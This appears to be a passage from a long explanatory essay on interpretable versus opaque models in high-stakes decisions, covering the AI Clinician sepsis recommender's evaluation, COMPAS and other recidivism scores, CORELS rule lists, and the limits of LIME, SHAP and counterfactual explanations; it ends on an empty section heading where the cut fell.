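The researchers estimated the results of the recommended doses from records of 79,073 stays in other US intensive care units, without testing the recommendations on patients. Their method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the program would have recommended. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, a patient who received it in three blocks in a row would count 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times. Patients who received other doses get little or no weight.

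On the scale from −100 to +100, the doctors' treatment had a median value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. Taken literally, that difference means deaths would fall by more than half. This would be astonishing for a disease in which, as the researchers noted, a decade or more of attempts to develop new treatments had failed. They also found that patients whose doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations had the lowest death rate. They called for clinical trials before any use.

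Three of them, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also co-wrote Gottesman's paper, which had described the weaknesses of such evaluations earlier that year. In its test of a similar sepsis program on 3,855 patients, only 25 had received the recommended treatment in every block, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 blocks instead of 13. The AI Clinician's evaluation reduced this problem by assuming that the program would give some other dose 1% of the time, so no patient's weight fell to zero. But a single mismatch could still make a patient count about 2,000 times less than a match would, if doctors had given the two doses equally often.

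Gottesman and colleagues also tested whether a low death rate among patients whose doses matched a program's recommendations is a good sign. They drew the same graph for a program that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Patients whose treatment was closest to these bad recommendations also did best. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients whose doses were far from the recommendations were mostly very ill.

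### What the critics found

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found a warning sign in the AI Clinician's results. In most of the 500 versions of the model that its developers built, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors had. Jeter and colleagues argued that the evaluation discounted the hardest cases.

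The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that the policy of giving no drugs looked good because the method tested it only on the healthiest patients, who had needed none. They denied that this had inflated the score of the AI Clinician, which recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. That is a good answer to the charge that the program did well by avoiding treatment, but it doesn't show that the score of 84.5 was right. It also confirms that the method can make a terrible policy look better than real doctors.

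Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one patient, it recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was below the usual target. The AI Clinician's developers objected that this was one chart from a different model, so it is weak evidence about the AI Clinician. But Gottesman and colleagues' own programs had also often recommended very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients get aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so a program with almost no records of the alternative may rate the alternative as better. The AI Clinician was partly protected against this because it left out treatments that doctors had rarely tried. In about two-thirds of its states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment at least 5% of the time.

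The two groups came closest to agreeing about explanation. The 2018 paper had called the recommendations "clinically interpretable" because a second model ranked the factors that mattered most across all patients, and the ranking looked sensible. Jeter and colleagues answered that such a ranking doesn't explain any individual dose. The developers agreed and said the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients.

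Besides a ranking, a program of this type could show the doctor how many past patients in the same state had received the recommended dose, how ill they were and how many survived. If there were nine such patients, all less ill than hers, she would have a good reason to ignore the recommendation. She might also want to know whether the program would give the same recommendation twice. When Gottesman and colleagues reran a simpler version with a different random starting point for the clustering, the new recommendations matched the originals only 26% of the time.

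### What later work has found

In 2018, Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that its developers planned to test the AI Clinician in UK hospitals. In 2026, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* still listed the first hospital study as enrolling patients. A second study, which would run the program in real time, had not started enrolling. In that study, according to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, researchers will ask doctors whether a suggested dose seems appropriate and whether they would change their prescription. Both studies are observational, so neither will assign patients at random to care with or without the program.

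Researchers still test newer sepsis recommenders mainly on old records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) used a Boston database like the AI Clinician's, and one of its measures was how often the program agreed with the doctors. A program that copied the doctors would score perfectly on that measure. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, reviewed the wider field and found many proposed treatment policies but few studies of whether using them improves care.

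A program can also perform well on average but give poor advice for the patients who need it most. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a different sepsis program on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions, but among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, they scored 2.98 points lower. The second difference was too uncertain to show that the program was worse than the doctors for these patients, but its performance was statistically significantly worse for them than for other patients. Severity alone did not explain this, because the program kept most of its advantage among the most severely ill. This evaluation also used importance sampling, so even the favourable overall result needs confirmation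 in a trial.

OVISS, a reinforcement-learning study, produced advice that a doctor can state in a sentence. It examined when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, to the usual first one, norepinephrine. It favoured adding vasopressin when norepinephrine reached about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors had typically waited until 0.37, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026). *ABC'S of AI* (2026) urges caution because OVISS found a larger reduction in deaths than randomised trials of such drugs would suggest. The reduction in those trials was about 5%, with a margin of error that includes no benefit.

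A clear threshold also makes the advice easier to test. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial in which hospitals start vasopressin at a threshold of either 0.1 or 0.4. The trial can show whether starting earlier helps, although it does not test the OVISS program.

### Facts that the software lacks

Even a program that had done well in a trial would not know everything about the patient. The AI Clinician's developers unintentionally gave an example when they defended it. Jeter's chart showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed very low for more than ten hours while the doctors hardly raised the dose of vasopressor. The developers wrote that "external factors" probably explained this, which suggests the doctors had a reason that was not in the data. A doctor at the bedside often knows such reasons, for instance that the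 patient has reacted badly to a drug or has asked for comfort rather than more treatment.

A list of the program's inputs would show a doctor which facts she must allow for herself, but not how far the program has already adjusted for the others. Suppose a program normally suggests 100 mg of a drug but suggests 50 mg for a patient with weak kidneys. A doctor who sees only "50 mg" may halve it again because of the kidneys and give 25 mg, a quarter of the normal dose. A judge who counts a criminal record twice makes the same mistake. If the screen showed "reduced from 100 mg because of kidney function", the doctor would leave the dose alone.

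Without the reasons for a system's recommendations, a doctor has to either follow all of them or override some on instinct. Critics can also reply that doctors who override good advice will sometimes choose a worse treatment. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments on doctors' reliance on software.

### Fitting the treatment to the patient

Someone has to decide what a recommender should aim for. The AI Clinician's reward counted only whether the patient survived. Its developers defended that choice because survival "is what matters to patients", and because treatments that improved short-term measures such as blood pressure have sometimes reduced survival. But some patients would accept a slightly higher risk of death to avoid pain, disability or time on machines, all of which the reward left out. Zhao warns that the weights on different outcomes reflect judgments about what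 matters, and that rewarding short hospital stays, for example, can encourage doctors to discharge patients too early.

Suppose a program ranks depression drugs by the chance of recovery, with drug X first at 50% and drug Y second at 45%. Drug X causes substantial weight gain in 30% of patients and drug Y in 5%. Someone who has struggled with her weight for years may well prefer drug Y, but neither she nor her doctor can make that choice sensibly if the program shows only "drug X".

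However, an opaque model could meet this need. Its developers could publish its goal and have it show a separate prediction for each outcome. The patient could then weigh the outcomes for herself without knowing how the model calculated them. Her values are therefore a reason to disclose the goal and the alternatives, but a much weaker reason to require that the model itself be interpretable.

### Can a patient consent to advice that nobody can explain?

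To give informed consent, a patient should know what a treatment is meant to do, its main risks and the reasonable alternatives. If the doctor can say only that the software recommended the drug, the patient can't tell whether it suits her.

Defenders of opaque models answer that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard set out this argument before criticising it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood or why electroconvulsive therapy relieves severe depression. People are not transparent either, and a doctor may invent a tidy reason for a decision she made by instinct.

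The comparison with drugs is a good argument against demanding complete explanations. But a doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still use trial results to tell a patient how much it has helped people with the same illness and what side effects to expect. No trial has yet provided that information about the AI Clinician. The doctor can also say why she is offering lithium to this patient, even though nobody fully knows how it acts on the brain. When an opaque program recommends a drug, she may know exactly how the drug acts but not why the program chose it over the alternatives.

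Hatherley and colleagues accept that the argument is powerful against a ban on opaque systems, but they think doctors can still have good reasons to prefer interpretable ones. Whether proof of accuracy should be enough is a larger philosophical question. To obtain a patient's consent, a doctor could often do without the program's reasons if she had trial results for similar patients and her own reasons for offering the drug.

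### Who answers for a wrong dose?

If a patient is harmed, a court will usually ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have. Hatherley and colleagues cite concerns that opaque systems make it harder to assign legal liability and weaken doctors' accountability for errors. A doctor may have to explain why she followed a harmful recommendation or rejected a good one. Without the reasons behind the recommendation, she may find the usual dose legally safer, even when the program is right.

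Reasons can also show where a mistake came from. Suppose a nurse weighs a patient at 176 pounds and types 176 into a box meant for kilograms. The patient weighs 80 kg, so a program that doses by weight will suggest more than twice the right amount. If the screen shows "dose based on a weight of 176 kg", the doctor may catch the error before giving the drug. If she sees only the dose, investigators may later have to work out whether the fault lay with the data, the program or her judgment.

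The law could handle much of this without explanations. Hospitals or developers could accept liability for the software's errors, and investigators could find the wrong weight afterwards in a stored record of the inputs. Explanations might even leave doctors worse off, since a lawyer could argue that a doctor who saw the reasons should have spotted the flaw in them. That would be fair if the reasons included a weight of 176 kg for a slim patient, but a doctor with two minutes to choose a dose should not be blamed for overlooking a hidden confounding factor that the developers also missed.

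## Does insisting on interpretable models cost accuracy?

If interpretable models made more mistakes than opaque ones, judges and doctors would have to weigh the value of having reasons against the harm from those mistakes. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, says it is a myth that accuracy must suffer, particularly for data in rows and columns, such as criminal records or laboratory results. Many people assume it must, because a complex model can pick up patterns that a short list of points misses. Research on reoffending mostly supports Rudin, but any loss of accuracy depends on how simple the model has to be.

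### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Reoffending is hard to predict from a person's record. Suppose 100 people have identical records and 60 of them reoffend. The best a model can do is predict that all 100 will, and it will be wrong about 40. A neural network with millions of weights has the same limit as a one-line rule, because nothing in the records separates the 60 from the 40.

Limited data also makes good models hard to tell apart. If a model predicts correctly for 66% of 1,000 people, chance could easily move that figure by two or three points in another sample of the same size. Many different models will therefore score about as well as the best one. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but conflicting accounts of the same crime.

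Rudin argues that a large and varied Rashomon set probably contains at least one simple model. She offers this as a conjecture about most datasets, not all. In support, she points out that very different methods often perform about equally well on the same data. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards, but interpretable models predicted just as well.

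A model that people can read may even be more accurate, because reading it can help them find errors in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger improvements came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

Simple models take more work to build. Someone has to decide what counts as interpretable in the field, and a computer then has to search a huge number of possible models for a good one that meets that requirement. Rudin thinks the extra work is worthwhile when a flawed model could keep someone in prison.

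### Three rules that matched COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tried to match COMPAS with a model that anyone could read. They used records from Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica had published. Their program, CORELS, produced this list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
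2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The 24-year-old man with four convictions from the invented score is too old for the first two rules, but the third applies, so the list predicts arrest. His lawyer can see that turning 25 won't change the prediction, but that it would change if one of the convictions belonged to somebody else.

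The list also makes it easy to find things a judge might object to. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. Its prediction for a 20-year-old man with one prior offence changes to "no arrest" when he turns 21.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of people misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

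If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to test each one, so CORELS discards them in batches. Suppose the best complete list so far has a value of 0.37, and the first two rules of another list already cause so many errors that no continuation could get below 0.38. The program can then drop every list that begins with those two rules. When no candidates remain, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower value on the data. According to Rudin, this took less than a minute for the Florida records.

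The proof applies only to rule lists and only to the people whose records the program used, so Angelino and colleagues also tested the lists on people whose records they had held back. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

COMPAS is easy to match, however, and its secret formula may be fairly simple, so matching it is little evidence about whether complexity helps. For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited people online to read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County and predict who would reoffend. Their pooled predictions were right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well.

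Dressel and Farid's experiment is better evidence for using simple formulas than for relying on intuition without any model. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated it in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But the participants had learned after each case whether they were right, which judges seldom do. Without that feedback, people fell further behind the algorithms. Algorithms also beat people on three other datasets, and when both had more detailed information about each defendant.

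### What the simplest models lose

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared interpretable models with opaque ones that really are complex, using the records of 1,954 people in Broward County and about 250,000 in Kentucky. The table gives the AUCs for predicting reoffending within two years, defined as any new charge in Broward and as a new charge that led to a conviction in Kentucky. Boosted trees and random forests combine many small decision trees. The Public Safety Assessment is a published points system that Kentucky's courts used.

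| Model | Broward County | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Additive model with a graph for each factor | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Additive model with 28 yes/no conditions in Kentucky | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| Points table from RiskSLIM | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not tested |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |

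In Broward, the additive model with graphs did slightly better than both opaque models in the table. Logistic regression with many factors did best, at 0.670, but Wang and colleagues did not count it as interpretable because it could use so many factors. Kentucky had far more data, which gives a complex model more to learn from, and boosted trees came first on all twelve outcomes the researchers tried, though their lead was small. For the outcome in the table, they put eight more pairs of people out of every 1,000 in the right order than the additive model with graphs did. Caruana and colleagues also used an additive model with graphs for pneumonia.

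The points table lost much more accuracy, about 51 pairs in every 1,000. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five. No points means a 12% risk, and one, two and three points mean 27%, 50% and 73%. A defendant could check his score in his head. But the table doesn't include age, so a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old who each have two prior arrests get the same estimate.

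A court that wants interpretable models therefore has to decide what counts as interpretable. The additive model with graphs can use every factor in the data, but few judges would study dozens of graphs. The version with 28 conditions uses only 14 factors and was almost as accurate. A judge could look up how much each factor added to a defendant's score, although she would need a computer or some time to check the total.

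Using a model from another place reduced accuracy more than choosing an interpretable one did. When Wang and colleagues built boosted trees from Kentucky's records and tested them in Broward, the AUC was 0.617, compared with 0.659 for trees built from Broward's own records. In Kentucky, trees built from Broward's records had an AUC of 0.689, compared with 0.757 for trees built from Kentucky's own. Differences in how reoffending was defined may account for part of these gaps. Even so, a county choosing a tool would probably gain more from local data than from a more complex model.

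### A test in Catalan prisons

A more recent comparison comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Staff consider its scores in decisions about parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to find out what happened after 17,542 releases. They counted a person as a reoffender if that person committed a crime within five years of release and went back to prison for it.

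Singh and Castillo built a scoring system with whole-number points and compared it with CatBoost, a boosted-tree method that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi. They tested both on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of reoffenders a model flags and the share of other people it clears. Guessing would score 50%. The points system scored 70.0% and CatBoost 70.7%.

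CatBoost missed 12% of the people who reoffended, while the points system missed 17%. But CatBoost wrongly flagged 47% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the points system. With either model, an agency could trade one kind of error for the other by moving the cutoff.

The existing version of RisCanvi scored only 55.3% and missed 84% of reoffenders. Its simple form, logistic regression, did not make it accurate. The new models had the advantage of much more data.

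None of these researchers tested tabular foundation models, a newer kind of opaque model that developers train on millions of artificial tables before giving it any real data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, found that their model beat boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A new comparison on criminal records might therefore favour opaque models more than the older ones did, although no model can use information that the records lack.

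### Rules for choosing an action

Angelino and colleagues warn that CORELS lists are for prediction only. The lists do not account for how serious each kind of mistake is or for the cost of collecting the information, and they cannot show what would happen if a judge or doctor acted differently.

Lakkaraju and Rudin (2017) tried to fill these gaps in *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Treatment Regimes*. Their method also produces a list of if-then rules, but each rule ends in an action. An invented list for asthma might begin: "If the patient has had no attack this year, prescribe a reliever inhaler. Otherwise, if a breathing test shows poor lung function, add a daily steroid." In this example, only patients who have had an attack need the breathing test. The program looks for a list with good expected outcomes and low costs for both tests and treatments. It builds lists rule by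 rule and spends most of its time on the partial lists that look most promising.

The researchers tried the method on records of asthma treatment and of judges' bail decisions. Like the developers of the AI Clinician, they had to estimate how people would have fared under decisions that nobody had made. Hidden confounding can distort such estimates for both the list and an opaque model, which makes comparing them much harder than comparing two risk scores, though a doctor can at least see what the list leaves out.

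### Images, free text and long records

Rudin's argument works best when each factor means something on its own, as age and blood pressure do. A list of the ten most important pixels would not tell a radiologist why a scan suggests pneumonia, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin and Carlson (2019) accept in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that deep learning has an advantage in computer vision, but they say it has none for most problems.

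For images, Rudin points to networks that classify birds by comparing them with stored examples. Researchers made these by adapting opaque networks, and they were about as accurate as the originals but harder to train. They are also only partly interpretable. A person can see that the network matched a bird's throat with a stored throat, but what counts as similar was learned by the network in training.

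Opaque models may also lose some of their accuracy advantage on images outside the laboratory. Rudin cites a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays. Its developers found that it was using the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word can help a network predict pneumonia in one hospital but cause errors in another.

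Free text is a less clear-cut exception. The records of New York's electrical grid included written repair tickets, yet the most accurate models Rudin's team found were simple ones, built after people had worked out which facts in the tickets mattered. Today a language model could pull facts such as "lives alone" out of a nurse's notes, and a doctor could check them against the notes before an interpretable model used them. But the interpretable model would miss any fact that nobody thought to ask for, whereas an opaque model that read the whole text might have used it.

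The evidence is thinnest for long patient records, which can combine years of test results, notes and scans. Rudin cites research in which logistic regression did as well as deep neural networks on medical records, including a 2015 study of diabetes that used insurance claims. That study predates language models that can read a patient's whole file, so it is weak evidence about them. Simple models are also sometimes much less accurate than complex ones, as logistic regression was when compared with neural networks in the original pneumonia project. Caruana's newer model was meant to be as accurate as the networks and as easy to interpret as logistic regression.

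### Who should have to prove that complexity helps?

Rudin would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use an opaque model. Companies can profit from such a model without being responsible for each prediction, while a prisoner may serve extra years because of a wrong one. A prisoner also can't realistically build a rival model and show that it works as well.

She suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would let organisations introduce an opaque model but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

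Kentucky's results show why the stricter rule would be hard to apply. A regulator would have to decide whether an AUC of 0.751 is equal to one of 0.759. Under the milder rule, a court would see both figures and could decide whether ranking eight more pairs in 1,000 correctly was worth the loss of a readable model. Rudin also concedes that too broad a ban could discourage companies from developing useful products. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they then release to the public.

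Either rule would give sellers a reason to build a poor interpretable model and report that it had failed. Rudin complains that researchers already put more effort into tuning their own methods than the competing ones. Someone independent would need to run the comparison. The same caution applies to the evidence on Rudin's side, since she co-wrote both the CORELS and Kentucky studies. Singh and Castillo had no part in either study and got a similar result, but they used a scoring method she helped develop.

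### When equally accurate models disagree about a person

The existence of many good models supports Rudin's argument, but it creates a problem for the person a court is assessing. Suppose two models each make three mistakes about the same ten people. If they are wrong about the same three, they agree about everyone. If they are wrong about three different people each, they disagree about six, and each of those six would get a different result if the agency had picked the other model.

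Singh and Castillo worked out how bad this can get. If the models in a large set are each wrong about a share e of people, two of them picked at random will agree, on average, about at least this share:

$$1 - 2e(1-e)$$

Two models that each predict a yes-or-no outcome with a 35% error rate would agree on 54.5% of people if their errors were independent. Real models usually agree more often because they tend to be wrong about the same people.

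Singh and Castillo collected 78 scoring systems for the Catalan data, all with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups such as men and women. Two systems picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. For the rest, most of whom were close to the cutoff, two random systems disagreed roughly three times in ten. Earlier researchers often found more disagreement, including on COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo think they may have found less because they accepted only models that met extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's score because of progress in rehabilitation.

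Even systems that agreed on the prediction often gave very different weights to the same factors. One might rate a prisoner high risk mainly because of his education and another mainly because of his age at his first offence. If the prison shows him the first system's points, he will see correctly how it scored him, but he may wrongly conclude that his education makes him dangerous. Rudin regards the variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, but an agency could also pick the one that suits it best.

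Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In the university's press release, idw's *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* (2026), Singh said it would be hard to justify a higher score that came from choosing by chance between equally good models. Averaging the models would also remove the element of chance, but the prisoner would then have 78 sets of points to check instead of the one he has under the lowest-score policy.

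The policy had a balanced accuracy of 70.6%, about the same as CatBoost. It wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for a typical single points system, and missed 31% of those who did, compared with 17%. Among the 1,881 people in the test, it produced about 200 fewer false alarms and missed about 77 more reoffenders. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on what the missed reoffenders did and what happens to people who are wrongly flagged.

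The researchers did not compare their policy with a single model that uses a higher cutoff, which would also produce fewer false alarms and more missed reoffenders. The result also depends on which models are in the set, since adding another can lower people's scores but never raise them. An agency would need to fix the set in advance, or defence lawyers would have good reason to keep proposing new models.

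Singh and Castillo recommend the policy only for decisions that can punish someone. It would not work for sepsis, where too little or too much of a drug can kill a patient. If two equally good programs suggested very different doses, the doctor would learn only that the records did not show which dose was better, and she would have to rely on trials and her own examination of the patient.

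## Can an explanation added to an opaque model be trusted?

The two best-known methods for explaining an opaque model after the fact are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Both change the inputs, run the model again and work out from the new outputs which inputs mattered, so neither needs access to the model's internal workings.

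The invented risk score is a convenient test of these methods because anyone can compare the methods' results with the score's formula. The 24-year-old man has 3 points, 1 for his age and 2 for his four convictions, which put his risk at 50%.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME makes many altered copies of one person's record and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a short weighted sum, to the results. Copies that are more like the original record count more in the fit. The weights in the simple model are the explanation.

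Suppose the copies of the 24-year-old are aged 22 to 26, have three, four or five convictions, and all count equally. The score assigns a 50% risk to the copies aged 22 to 24 and a 27% risk to those aged 25 and 26. The number of convictions makes no difference, because every copy has at least three. The straight line that best fits these results falls by about 7 percentage points per year of age.

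A lawyer who read this explanation would conclude that her client's risk drops by 7 points a year and that his record is irrelevant. In fact, his risk drops by 23 points on his 25th birthday and then stays the same, and his record accounts for two of his three points. LIME would have shown that his convictions matter if some of the copies had had none. The explanation therefore depends on how much the copies differ from the original, and whoever runs the program chooses that.

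### SHAP: dividing the output among the inputs

SHAP starts from a baseline, such as the score of a typical person, and divides the difference between that baseline and the person's own score among the inputs. It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. For the 24-year-old, the calculation needs four risks:

| Factors included | Risk |
|---|---|
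| Neither | 5% |
| Under 25 only | 12% |
| At least three convictions only | 27% |
| Both | 50% |

The effect of each factor depends on which one comes first. Adding his age first raises the risk from 5% to 12%, but adding it after the convictions raises it from 27% to 50%. SHAP takes the average over both orders:

$$\text{Age: } \tfrac{1}{2}(12-5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(50-27) = 15$$

$$\text{Convictions: } \tfrac{1}{2}(27-5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(50-12) = 30$$

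The two shares add up to 45 percentage points, the full difference between 5% and 50%. They always add up this way, and an input that never affects the output always gets a share of zero. But the 25 items on the general COMPAS scale would produce more than 33 million combinations of factors, so programs usually estimate the shares. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes a fast version that trains a neural network to make the estimates, so one opaque model is used to explain another.

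Even exact shares are easy to misread. If the convictions turned out to belong to another man, a lawyer might subtract their 30 points and expect a risk of 20%. The correct figure is 12%, because removing the convictions from this man's record lowers his risk by 38 points.

The shares also change with the baseline. If the baseline is people under 25 with no convictions, the man starts at 12%, his convictions get all 38 points and his age gets none. Both calculations are correct, but only the earlier one would show a judge who wanted to be lenient because of his youth that his age had raised the score.

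### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, but it isn't always obvious which change is smallest. The 24-year-old would have been rated medium at 25 and low with two fewer convictions, so the explanation depends on how the designers compare a year of age with two convictions.

Developers can restrict the search for counterfactuals to things a person can change, such as finishing a training course, but a score based only on age and criminal record has no such inputs. A counterfactual can still show whether correcting a mistake in the record would change the score. Glenn Rodríguez had to work that out himself by comparing his form with those of other prisoners.

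A counterfactual explanation describes how the model behaves, which may have little to do with how the world works. For the pneumonia models of the 1990s, an accurate counterfactual would have been "if this patient had asthma, the predicted risk of death would be lower".

### When explanations of the same case disagree

For the same man and the same score, the methods give these results:

| Method | Age | Convictions |
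|---|---|---|
| The score's own points | 1 point | 2 points |
| LIME, with small changes to his record | 7 points of risk per year | no effect |
| SHAP, compared with someone who has neither factor | 15 points of risk | 30 points of risk |
| SHAP, compared with under-25s without convictions | no effect | 38 points of risk |
| Counterfactual | medium at 25 | low with two fewer |

The methods disagree partly because they answer different questions. Here, a reader can use the points to see what each result leaves out. With an opaque model, a judge would have no points to check, and someone who wanted to play down the role of age could choose the method that gave it no effect.

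### How outsiders misread COMPAS

Journalists and researchers have faced the same difficulty in explaining COMPAS from the outside. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County with what they did over the next two years. In one example, COMPAS gave a score of 8, or high risk, to a black woman of 18 who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. It gave a 3 to a white man of 41 who had shoplifted tools and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for another theft.

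The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* show how differently the errors fell on the two groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated medium or high among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share who reoffended among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica considered the second row evidence of racial bias. Northpointe disagreed, judging fairness by whether a score meant much the same for both groups. The third row suggests that it did. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder on the federal courts' website, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show bias. Popoola and Sheppard cite proofs that no score can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once when two groups reoffend at different rates. Publishing the formula would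 not have settled which definition matters most.

But the formula would have helped with ProPublica's other finding, a claim about what drives the score. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS ratings, using race, sex, age group, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended. LIME does much the same for a single case. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who had no earlier offences, faced a felony charge and did not reoffend, ProPublica's figures imply an 18% chance of a medium or high rating. For a black man who was otherwise the same, it was 26%, or 45% higher. For the violence score, the increase was 77%.

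Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that ProPublica had probably mistaken some of the effect of age for an effect of race. They started from the equation in Northpointe's guide, in which a person's total is lower only if they are older now or were older at their first arrest. At any given age, people with no record before their current arrest should therefore have the lowest totals. If each year of age counted equally, as the equation implied, those lowest totals would form a straight line when plotted against age.

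The researchers estimate that each extra year of age lowers the violence total by 0.205 up to about age 22, by 0.070 from then until the mid-thirties, and by only 0.026 after about 48. An 18-year-old's total is therefore about 0.9 higher than that of a 24-year-old with the same record. ProPublica's regression put everyone under 25 in one group. If the black defendants in that group were younger on average than the white ones, the effect of their youth would show up as an effect of race.

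The curve also gives another explanation for the pair in *Machine Bias*. On the general scale, it puts an 18-year-old about 1.1 above a 41-year-old, regardless of race. In the guide's composite group, a difference of 0.2 could move a person from a 7 to an 8.

Rudin and colleagues then removed the estimated effect of age and tried to predict the rest of each score. Their predictions were almost as accurate without race as with it, so they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, apart from race's links with age and criminal history. This conclusion is less secure than their criticism of ProPublica because they had no data on the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about substance abuse, and the answers may be linked to race. They acknowledged that only the company could check their reconstruction.

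Their argument also doesn't change the unequal error rates. Rudin and colleagues replied that a model using only age would be just as "unfair" by ProPublica's measure. This shows that such a gap can arise without using race, but it does little to help the people the score wrongly flagged.

Northpointe replied that the researchers had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for the full formula, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the model transformed its variables. The researchers quote this reply in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), and object that the description "is an equation!" Northpointe's reply suggests that the researchers were right about the curve, and that anyone who had relied on the guide misunderstood how age affected the score.

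Other outside accounts of COMPAS have had problems too. Dressel and Farid counted all 137 items on the questionnaire as inputs to the risk score, a mistake that equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* corrected. Stevenson and Slobogin modelled the score with straight lines, and Caruana and other researchers used curves. Rudin and colleagues think both models could be wrong because they lacked many of the questionnaire answers that COMPAS uses. If age is correlated with a missing answer, for example, some of that answer's effect will appear in the model as an effect of age.

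In a draft of their paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) mistakenly wrote that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The final version correctly describes three age groups. Anyone could check this because ProPublica had published its data and code, which also allowed the researchers to find the flaw in its analysis. Nobody outside the company that sells COMPAS and its customers could check COMPAS in the same way.

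### A sensible explanation of a bad model

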